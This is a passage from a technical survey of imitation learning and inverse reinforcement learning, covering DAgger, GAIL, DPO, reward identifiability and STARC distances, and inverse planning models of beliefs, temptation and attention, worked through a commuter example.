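2. Let the clone act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on all of it, and return to step 2.

The data soon include states near the kerb. The extra cost is now roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A good driver can steer back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. On the ridge, u can be almost as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

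DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game, where a human gave the corrections, and on Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planner gave them. However, Jain and colleagues point out that human time becomes the bottleneck when a person has to correct the mistakes.

Later work found that the quadratic growth can disappear even without corrections. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues, who compared the clone with the demonstrator over whole trajectories instead of single steps. They assumed that the learner's set of possible policies includes the demonstrator's and is not too large. The squared distance between the two distributions of trajectories then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. This limits how much worse the clone can do under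 any reward. Because the distance is measured over whole trajectories, it already includes the consequences of early mistakes, and they don't have to be counted separately.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because ε may depend on T. Suppose the clone uses one policy with d adjustable numbers at every step. Then n recordings of T steps give it nT examples to learn from, and ε is roughly d/(nT). The bound, T²ε, is then about Td/n, which grows linearly with T. If each step needs its own policy, there are T times as many numbers to learn, and the bound grows quadratically again.

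Real clones often don't meet these conditions. Jain and colleagues list reasons why clones make mistakes, including too few demonstrations, imperfect optimisation, policies that can't represent what the demonstrator does, and information the demonstrator has but the learner lacks.

### Matching how often the demonstrator does each thing

Ho and Ermon asked what policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which lists how often a policy is expected to visit each state and take each action there, with later steps discounted. The table gives these numbers for the noisy commuter and for the odd imitator from the previous section, both starting from Home. The imitator chooses once, at random, between going to Work for good and never leaving Home.

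| Place | Action | Noisy commuter | Odd imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | 1.04 | 2.89 |
| Home | go | 2.56 | 0.71 |
| Work | stay | 4.55 | 6.40 |
| Work | go | 1.85 | 0 |

Both have the same total at Work, 6.40, but their occupancy measures differ. An occupancy measure determines its policy, which can be recovered by division. For example, the noisy commuter leaves Home with probability 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.04), or 0.71. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value, so two policies with the same occupancies are equally good under every possible reward.

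Ho and Ermon prove that maximum-causal-entropy IRL with no restrictions on the reward is the dual of a simpler problem, which is to find the most random policy among those with the demonstrator's occupancies. This problem has one constraint for each combination of state and action. A standard way to solve such problems is to assign each constraint a multiplier, and here the multipliers are the rewards with their signs reversed. IRL finds the multipliers, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the corresponding rewards. But only one policy has the demonstrator's occupancies, so with perfect data the two steps return the demonstrator's policy. A learner can therefore try to match the occupancies directly, without finding a reward.

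In practice the data are never perfect. In a large world, a finite record contains no examples of most states and actions, and an exact match would forbid the learner from ever trying them. Ho and Ermon therefore consider a looser version:

minimise (distance between the learner's and demonstrator's occupancies) − (entropy of the learner's policy)

Each way of measuring the distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's corresponds to a restriction or penalty on rewards in the original IRL problem. For example, allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of a few features leads to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. This method scales well, but it can fail to imitate the demonstrator if no such reward explains the behaviour.

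### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon chose a distance that a classifier can estimate. In their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the learner runs its current policy, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the demonstrator's. The learner then uses the discriminator's output as a temporary reward and takes one reinforcement learning step to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. These two steps repeat. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images in a similar way.

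GAIL lets the learner practise in the states that its own mistakes lead to, without anyone having to correct it. It also avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure walk, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. With enough data, cloning performed satisfactorily on four other walking and running tasks, and it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL's drawback is that it needs about as much practice as it took to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

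GAIL doesn't recover what the demonstrator wants, because its temporary reward only measures how the demonstrator differs from the current learner. Once the learner succeeds, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so the reward is constant and gives no reason to prefer any action. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as a form of IRL.

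### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the same move for data in which people compare two answers from a language model and choose the better one. The older approach fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model on it, with a penalty of strength β for straying from a reference model. The best policy for this objective has a known form, which *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) also uses: each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that question. The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers, so developers can put this expression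 in place of the reward and train the policy directly on people's choices. Suppose β is 1 and the policy makes answer A twice as likely as the reference model does, and answer B half as likely. The rewards then differ by log 4, so under the usual model of choice people prefer A four times out of five. DPO needs no separate reward model, though a reward remains implicit in the policy.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

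Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that cloning is equivalent to a form of IRL in which the possible rewards are the logarithms of the policies' action probabilities, multiplied by the entropy weight. The choice between the two methods therefore depends largely on whether the reward or the policy is easier to describe. If the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator fits the model, the error of both methods scales as d/n, where d is the number of quantities to learn. IRL does better when a simple reward explains the behaviour but the policy is hard to write down, as on the road network in the previous section, while cloning does better when the policy is simple and none of the available rewards leads to it.

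For robots, Jain and colleagues compared cloning with SAILOR, a method that learns a reward and a model of the world. The robot starts with a cloned plan, uses the model to predict the results of small changes to it, and picks the change whose predicted outcomes are most like the demonstrator's. SAILOR consistently outperformed clones trained on the same demonstrations, across 12 manipulation tasks and three dataset sizes. Clones given 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations still performed worse. The comparison was not fully equal, because SAILOR also practised in the environment.

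Cai and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models, using the same data, training and evaluation for each method. Their demonstrations contain experts' answers but not the reasoning behind them. To clone the answers exactly, a model that reasons first would have to sum the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to each answer, which is impractical. Their method, RARO, trains one model to act as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks wrongly, and both roles can earn partial credit for a tie.

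| Task | Model size | RARO's lead over methods without a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 points of accuracy |
| General mathematics | 7 billion | 8.2 points of accuracy |
| Poetry, judged against experts' poems by GPT-5 | 7 billion | 19.1 points of win rate |

The other methods included supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added explanations, and three rounds of DPO. On the number puzzle, RARO performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning that used a program to check the answers.

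These results are good evidence against plain cloning, but little evidence for recovering what a demonstrator wants. In both SAILOR and RARO, the learned reward measures resemblance to the demonstrator, much as in GAIL, and both methods let the learner practise. Resemblance can also be superficial. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a critic trained only to distinguish experts' reasoning from a model's tends to pick up on style rather than quality. The paper's remedy is to count the model's own reasoning as a good example when it reaches the expert's answer, and to add, as bad examples, copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted.

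### What a copy can't provide

A policy can predict what someone will do in familiar conditions, but it doesn't explain why they do it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a clone that learns to turn right at one intersection. The clone contains no information about whether the driver turned right to reach a school or to avoid a queue. Tran and colleagues therefore accept a policy as a basis for predicting travel, but ask for more before anyone interprets the result as travellers' preferences.

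An exact copy also repeats the demonstrator's mistakes, so a copy of the noisy commuter does no better than the commuter. Adversarial training doesn't remove this limit, because a discriminator can detect a learner that does better than the demonstrator as easily as one that does worse.

Always taking the action the commuter took most often improves on the commuter only if the rarer actions were mistakes. Such a copy would go to Work and stay there, which is the best plan under reward A. But if the commuter had good private reasons for the rarer actions, as in Rust's model, the copy would send them to work with a headache. The recordings can't show which is the case, so anyone who wants to do better than the demonstrator has to assume something about how the demonstrator's wants became actions.

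## The case for accepting a set of possible rewards

Even an observer who knows how a demonstrator's wants become actions usually can't narrow the possible rewards to one. In Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, the rewards that fit a given policy always include a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Many algorithms avoid such solutions by using a rule of thumb to pick one of the other rewards.

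Another response is to work out every reward that fits the behaviour and keep them all. The main argument for this is that much of the ambiguity is harmless. If every reward in the set leads to the same answer to a question, we can answer it without knowing which reward is true.

### Units and experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One, which they call representational, includes the zero reward and changes of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment. They write that the agent should not care whether its reward is in dollars or cents. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Any reward that isn't constant can be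 put in this standard form, with a lowest value of 0 and a highest value of 1.

The other kind is experimental ambiguity, which an observer can reduce by watching the agent in more environments. Suppose the commuter can also go to a Café. If the commuter goes to Work and stays there, the observer learns that Work is at least as good as the other two places, but not how the Café compares with Home. The observer could close Work and see where the commuter goes instead. If the commuter chooses the Café, in standard form Work has a reward of 1, Home has 0, and the Café is somewhere in between. To find out where, the observer could offer a choice between staying at the Café for good and a lottery that sends the commuter to Work for good with probability p and to Home for good otherwise. A commuter who takes the lottery when p is 0.5 values the Café at 0.5 or less. Each lottery can halve the remaining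 range, so ten lotteries give the Café's reward to within a thousandth.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn everything that behaviour can reveal about the reward. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. But no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, because every behaviour is optimal under it, including the commuter's.

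Tran and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the reward can change which behaviour is best when the agent's choices affect the number of steps. Suppose a driver gets a reward of −1 for each road segment, so that a route with three segments totals −3 and a route with five totals −5. If we add 2 to the reward for every segment, the totals become 3 and 5, and the driver should now take the longer route. This problem doesn't arise in the commuter example because the sequence of days never ends.

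### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

Few observers can rearrange the world to run such experiments. For a single environment with known dynamics and a known discount factor, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They do so if and only if one can turn the first reward into the second by some combination of these changes:

- positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number;
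- potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step;
- redistribution over next states, which changes how an action's reward depends on where the action leads, but keeps its expected reward the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that giving a learning program this kind of extra reward never changes the best policy, and that any other addition may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment.

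Reward A gives the commuter 1 for every step that begins at Work. Assigning a potential of 0 to Home and 10 to Work turns it into a new reward, reward B.

| Place | Action | Reward A | Amount added | Reward B | Action value under A | Action value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Home | go | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Work | stay | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
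| Work | go | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

Under reward B, the commuter gets 9 for pressing "go" at Home, loses 9 for pressing "go" at Work, and gets nothing for staying in either place. The two rewards look very different, but in both places the better action is still worth 0.9 more than the other. So a commuter with reward B has the same best plan as one with reward A and, at temperature 1, also takes the better action 71% of the time.

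This works because the potentials cancel out. A commuter who goes to Work and comes straight back gets 0 and then 1 under reward A, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. Under reward B, the same trip gives 9 and then −9, which is also worth 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. Along any path, each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it. Only the potential of the starting state is left, so the value of every policy changes by the same amount.

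Because the commuter's trips always succeed, redistribution can only change the rewards for events that never happen, such as staying at Home and ending up at Work. But suppose that one train in ten from Home turns back. A reward of 1 for every attempt to travel then has the same expected value as a reward of 10 when the train turns back and 0 when it arrives, so the commuter's behaviour would not show whether they are rewarded for setting off or for failing to arrive.

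### What noisy choices reveal

Skalse and Abate use these changes to determine how much behaviour reveals about the reward under each standard behavioural model. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, and the observer knows the noise level, then the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, including policies that the demonstrator would never follow.

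Optimal behaviour reveals less. To find another reward that explains the same behaviour, one can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly those values and every other action falls short by any amount. All the rewards that fit have the same best policies, but they can rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

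For example, let reward C be the same as reward A except that the commuter also loses 2 for each trip home from Work. The best plan is still to go to Work and stay there. One worse plan, starting from Home, is never to leave, which earns 0 under both rewards. Another is to travel back and forth on every step, which earns about 4.7 under reward A and −4.7 under reward C. An observer who watches an optimal commuter can't tell which of these two worse plans is better, because the commuter never makes the trip home.

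A noisy commuter does sometimes make that trip, and how often they make it is informative. For a Boltzmann-rational agent,

log(probability of one action / probability of another) = β × (difference in their action values)

Under reward A, staying at Work is worth 0.9 more than going, and under reward C it is worth 2.9 more. At temperature 1, the commuter therefore stays 71% of the time with reward A and 95% with reward C. Rarer mistakes are the ones that lose more reward, at least if the model of the commuter's mistakes is right.

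Noise also rules out the zero reward in this case, because a noisy commuter who got no reward from anything would choose each action half the time. For optimal behaviour, Skalse and Abate must also assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. They prove that without this assumption, the behaviour doesn't determine even the best policies. For example, a commuter who gets no reward from anything might happen to go to Work every day.

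How large is the set that remains? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a simple count for the maximum-causal-entropy model. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. They prove that the free numbers are the soft values of the states, and that for any choice of soft values exactly one reward fits:

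reward(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected V of the next state

A reward for the commuter has four numbers, and the policy supplies two of them. If we choose soft values of 12.4 at Home and 13.4 at Work, the formula gives reward A. Soft values of 12.4 and 3.4 give reward B. If both are 0, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, the trivial reward from the earlier section on recovering rewards. A longer recording gives a better estimate of the policy, but it can't help the observer choose between these soft values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to worlds with continuous states and actions, where the rewards for events that never happen also remain undetermined.

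An unknown noise level adds further ambiguity. A commuter with ten times reward A and a temperature of 10 behaves exactly like one with reward A and a temperature of 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. This doesn't affect the ranking of one person's policies, but it makes comparisons between people difficult. A commuter who goes to Work more reliably than another may care more about being there, or may just be less erratic.

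Skalse and Abate also give a general test of whether ambiguity matters. It doesn't matter for a given use of the reward if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result. Finding the best policy in the same environment passes this test under all three standard models, given their assumption about optimal demonstrators. Ranking all policies passes only under the two noisy models. They also show that anything computed from a source of data is at least as ambiguous as the source, so a more sophisticated algorithm can't reduce the ambiguity. All these guarantees assume that the behavioural model is correct and that the dynamics and discount factor stay the same.

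### A distance between rewards

In practice an inferred reward is likely to be slightly wrong, so it helps to measure how far it is from the true one. Ordinary distance is a misleading measure. If we write each reward as a list of four numbers, one for each action in each place, rewards A and B are about 13.5 apart, even though they lead to the same behaviour. The mirror image of reward A, which gives 1 at Home and 0 at Work, leads to the opposite behaviour but is only 2 away from A.

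Skalse and Abate's solution is a family of measures called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. Their main version works as follows:

1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that one can reach by potential shaping and redistribution, and choose the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters. If the sum is 0, leave it as it is.
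3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

For rewards A and B, the first step gives the same result: about −0.47 for staying at Home, 0.47 for staying at Work, 0.02 for going to Work and −0.02 for going Home. The STARC distance between A and B is therefore 0. The mirror image gives the same numbers with their signs reversed, so its distance from reward A is 1, the largest possible. Reward C is about 0.45 from reward A.

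The distance also limits regret. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. Skalse and Abate prove that

loss under the true reward ≤ U × (value of best policy − value of worst policy) × STARC distance

where both values are under the true reward, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on which two rewards one compares. They also prove a bound in the other direction. For any two rewards, there is some change of policy that looks acceptable under the inferred reward but causes a loss of at least a fixed fraction of the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

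Suppose the true reward is A, but an adviser has inferred reward C. Someone travels back and forth on every step, and the adviser tells them to stay at Home for good. This change is an improvement under C, but it loses 4.7 under A, where the best and worst policies differ by only 9. Recommending the best policy under C would have caused no loss, because the two rewards share a best policy. The bound is useful because it also covers partial improvements such as this one. However, U depends on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 may be acceptable in one environment and not in another.

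Under the two noisy models, any two rewards that fit the same behaviour have a STARC distance of 0, but under the optimal model the distance can be greater. Skalse and Abate didn't calculate the maximum, but they expect it to be quite large in most environments.

### Fixing one action's reward in advance

Economists who want a single answer usually fix the reward of one action in advance, as with the anchor in the section on recovering rewards. Kang presents a proof, originally by Magnac and Thesmar, that setting this reward to 0 determines all the others, given the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the approach by letting the analyst fix a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state, with any chosen weights.

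Different normalisations give different rewards for the same commuter.

| Reward | Home, stay | Home, go | Work, stay | Work, go | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The commuter likes being at Work |
| Reward B, with "stay" fixed at 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | The commuter likes the trip in and dislikes the trip home |
| Average fixed at 0 in each place | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | The commuter likes two of the actions and dislikes the other two |
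| Logarithm of each action's probability | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | The commuter dislikes everything, but some things more than others |

The rows differ only by potential shaping, so an analyst who only wants to compare policies can use any of them. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all the rewards that fit also give the same prediction of how a noisy agent would behave after losing some of its options, provided the dynamics and discount factor don't change. Their main contribution is a way to put valid confidence intervals on such results.

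The last column is less trustworthy. If we want to know what the commuter enjoys, we assume that an hour at Home is worth the same as an hour at Work when we set the reward for staying to 0 in both places, and that may be what we wanted to find out. Kang is right that the anchor is not a restriction, since a reward with this anchor can explain any noisy policy, but for the same reason no behaviour could contradict the assumption. Tran and colleagues similarly warn that two methods can produce the same policy while giving the reward different meanings.

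The assumption that the reward depends only on the place is different, because it could be false. Kang gives the condition on the dynamics under which this assumption determines the reward up to a constant, and the commuter's world meets that condition. Of the four rewards in the table, only reward A satisfies the assumption. The assumption also implies that the commuter takes the better action equally often in both places. If the commuter went to Work on 71% of mornings but stayed there only 60% of the time, no reward that depends only on the place would fit, and the analyst would know that something was wrong.

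Recent work offers other ways to choose a reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that moves from one place to another may like where it is going or dislike where it was. They consider rewards that can change over time, which makes the set of possible rewards even larger, and look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending a single unchanging reward for as long as it can explain the policy, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. They also propose looking for the reward that needs the fewest features. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose a reward, which gives a definite target for measuring errors. A simple or convenient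 reward need not be the true one, though. Looking for the fewest changes makes sense if we have reason to think that the agent's wants seldom change, whereas the least-squares rule mainly makes the target unique.

### Using the whole set

Most existing methods pick a reward that fits and then proceed as if it were true, according to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They object that there is usually no good reason for the choice, and no estimate of how much harm a wrong choice could do. They also consider Skalse and Abate's test too coarse, because a use fails it even when the rewards that fit disagree only slightly. Their alternative is to choose the answer whose worst-case loss is smallest:

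chosen answer = the x that minimises the largest loss(r, x) over all rewards r that fit the data

The remaining worst-case loss measures how poorly the data suit their intended use. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the data for that use.

Suppose we watch an optimal commuter and know only that the reward depends on the place and lies between 0 and 1. If we want a good policy for the same environment, we can choose to go to Work and stay there. This is optimal under every reward that fits, so the uninformativeness is 0. If we instead want to know how much better that policy is than never leaving Home, the difference is 9 times the gap between the rewards at Work and at Home, so it could be anything from 0 to 9. The safest estimate is 4.5, which could be wrong by as much as 4.5. If the commuter is noisy and we know that the temperature is 1, we can infer from the choices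 that the gap is 1. The difference is then exactly 9, and the uninformativeness is 0 again.

We can also use this approach to choose a reward. The safest choice is a kind of centre of the set. Like the centre of a ring, it can lie outside the set, so the best reward to use may be one that we know to be false.

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious when most of the rewards in the set are implausible. Bayesian methods avoid this by giving each reward a probability, but they need a prior, and Lazzati and Metelli designed their approach for cases where there isn't one. When even the safest answer has an unacceptable worst case, they say one must collect more data or settle for a weaker guarantee. The minimisation can also be hard to carry out. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in one proof-of-concept experiment.

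A more basic objection is that the true reward may not be in the set. If a false rumour about the trains keeps the commuter at Home all week, an observer who doesn't know about the rumour would conclude that Home is at least as good as Work, and would exclude reward A. A guarantee that holds for every reward in the set would then not extend to the true one.

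## The case for modelling beliefs, attention and planning

The false rumour about the trains would mislead every reward-inference method described so far, because they all assume that the commuter knows how the world works. Lapses of attention and short-sighted planning cause similar errors. One response is to infer the commuter's beliefs, attention and planning along with the reward.

Allowing for random mistakes isn't enough, because some mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

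According to Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar's *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), few methods allow for mistaken beliefs. They model the demonstrator in two parts, one that turns observations into beliefs and one that turns beliefs into actions. Most IRL attributes all error to the second part. Jarrett and colleagues allow for errors in both, because they want to understand behaviour rather than copy it. For example, anyone who wants to improve doctors' decisions with better guidelines first needs to know how the current decisions fall short.

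### One walk to a café

Suppose a woman walks to café A. Beforehand, we thought she was equally likely to prefer A or B, and we know that people go to the café they prefer 90% of the time. If we ignore her beliefs, Bayes' rule gives

probability that she prefers A = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that she wrongly thinks B is closed. If she does, she goes to A 90% of the time, whichever she prefers. This gives us four possibilities to compare.

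| She prefers | She thinks B is | Probability beforehand | Chance of going to A | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.508 |
| A | closed | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.218 |
| B | open | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| B | closed | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.218 |

The probability that she prefers A, which is the sum of the first two rows, is now only 0.73. Her walk is also evidence about her beliefs, since it raises the probability that she thinks B is closed from 0.30 to 0.44.

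Watching her for longer doesn't solve the problem. If she goes to A every day for a month, an observer who ignores beliefs becomes practically certain that she prefers A. An observer who allows for a lasting false belief never puts the probability above 0.77, because a woman who prefers B but thinks it is closed behaves just like one who prefers A. Evidence about what she knows would help more. If she walks past B's open door on her way to A, that rules out the false belief, and the probability goes back to 0.90.

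### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists have proposed that people understand each other by reasoning in much this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start with a generative model, which gives the probability of each action for someone with a given goal in given surroundings. They then invert it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

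The mathematics is close to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, with goals in place of rewards. But Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether it describes human judgement.

Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and were told that the dot was an alien heading for one of them. Each animation stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In the model, the alien is Boltzmann-rational, and until it reaches its goal, each step reduces the alien's reward by an amount proportional to the step's length.

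A wall stood in the alien's way, with a gap in some mazes. When the wall was solid and the alien went round it, people thought goals A and B were about equally likely. When there was a gap and the alien took the same path, they thought B was much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model makes the same inference because it compares the alien's path with the others available.

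The best version of the model correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings across 99 animations. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier moment, and the correlation was 0.95.

The best version let the alien change its goal along the way. A version with one fixed goal reached only 0.82 and 0.57. It could explain a change of direction only as noise, so in the first experiment it fitted people's ratings best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the version with changing goals. Standard IRL also explains the effects of a rumour as noise when it fits them with a higher temperature.

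These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgements, and people can misjudge each other. They support inverse planning more directly as an account of how people judge each other than as a way to find out what someone wants.

### Adding beliefs

In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues assumed that the alien could see everything, so its beliefs were always true. A 2017 model by Baker and others, Bayesian theory of mind, infers beliefs as well as goals. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean our ability to work out what others think and want. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she prefers Mexican food and that she knew the Mexican truck was there.

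Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, set out equations for this kind of inference. The agent has a belief about the state of the world, which it updates after each observation, and it chooses actions according to

P(action | belief, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the best plan that begins with the action)

The agent judges each route by what it believes, so an agent with a false belief may take a long route that it thinks is short. For every combination of a goal and a sequence of beliefs, the observer multiplies the combination's prior probability by the probability of each observed action and each change of belief. The café table shows this calculation for four combinations.

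Ying and colleagues tested whether people use such inferences when deciding if someone is worth watching. They recruited 222 people to play a treasure hunt, and later excluded 16 with negative scores. Each participant had to reach one of three chests, some of which were blocked by coloured barriers. Passing a barrier required an amulet, which only one of the wizards of that colour had. A second, computer-controlled player knew which wizards had the amulets but might be trying to reach a different chest. At each turn, the participant could pay a small amount to watch the other player take a step, or a larger amount to move.

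A model that infers the other player's goal and weighs the cost of watching against the cost of exploring predicted how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.83. Two halves of the participants correlated at 0.80, so a model could hardly have done much better. In one game, people stopped watching after about four steps, once it was clear that the other player was heading for a chest from which they would learn nothing useful. Models that didn't infer the other player's goal watched longer and spent about 84 to 86 points on average to finish the game, compared with 77 for people.

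### Temptation

Evans and colleagues combined false beliefs with inconsistent preferences over time. In IRL, a reward normally loses the same proportion of its value with each step of delay, so an agent's preference between two future rewards never changes as they get closer. People's preferences often do change, and a common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of discounting.

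Suppose k is 1 and we measure the delay in days. Someone who can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, they compare 3.23 with 3.44 and decide to wait, but when the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

The same thing can happen on a walk. Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. The café is five steps away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after three. When she sets out, the meal is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the doughnut 6/4, or 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal only 3.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call such an agent naive because it doesn't foresee the change. Beth has similar preferences but is what they call sophisticated. She knows what would happen at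 the shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

Both walks are puzzling if we assume consistent preferences. If Alice wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started, and if Beth wanted the café, she could have taken the short route. The model of Evans and colleagues explains such walks by jointly inferring the agent's preferences, beliefs, type and strength of discounting, and noise level.

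In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The model with inconsistent discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without it inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café (margin of error 7 points). This is too close to an even split to show that the model is right, but it counts against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often.

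When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walks without telling them what the walkers knew, people suggested false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Some suggested, for example, that Alice had not known about the nearer branch. Such explanations were also more probable under the model. In another experiment, people knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two of the walker's earlier trips, which suggested a preference for the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. Evans and colleagues say that future work should look for a standard other than human judgement for testing such algorithms.

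### Attention

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk of skidding, or may not have taken the ice into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer what a driver tends to ignore. They assume that before setting off, the driver picks some of the objects on the road to keep in mind, then plans the best route as if the others did not exist. Each possible selection has a score:

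score = value of the resulting route on the real road − number of objects + bias

The probability of a selection is proportional to the exponential of its score. The bias is a sum of weights, one for each selected object, and each weight depends on the object's type. A driver with a negative weight for ice tends to leave ice out of the selection. Banerjee and colleagues estimate the weights by finding those that make the observed routes most probable, summing the probabilities over all the selections the driver might have made.

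They first tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and ice, using 125 routes for each driver. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone but 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Drivers therefore have a strong reason to keep parked cars in mind whatever their bias, so their routes are weaker evidence of that bias.

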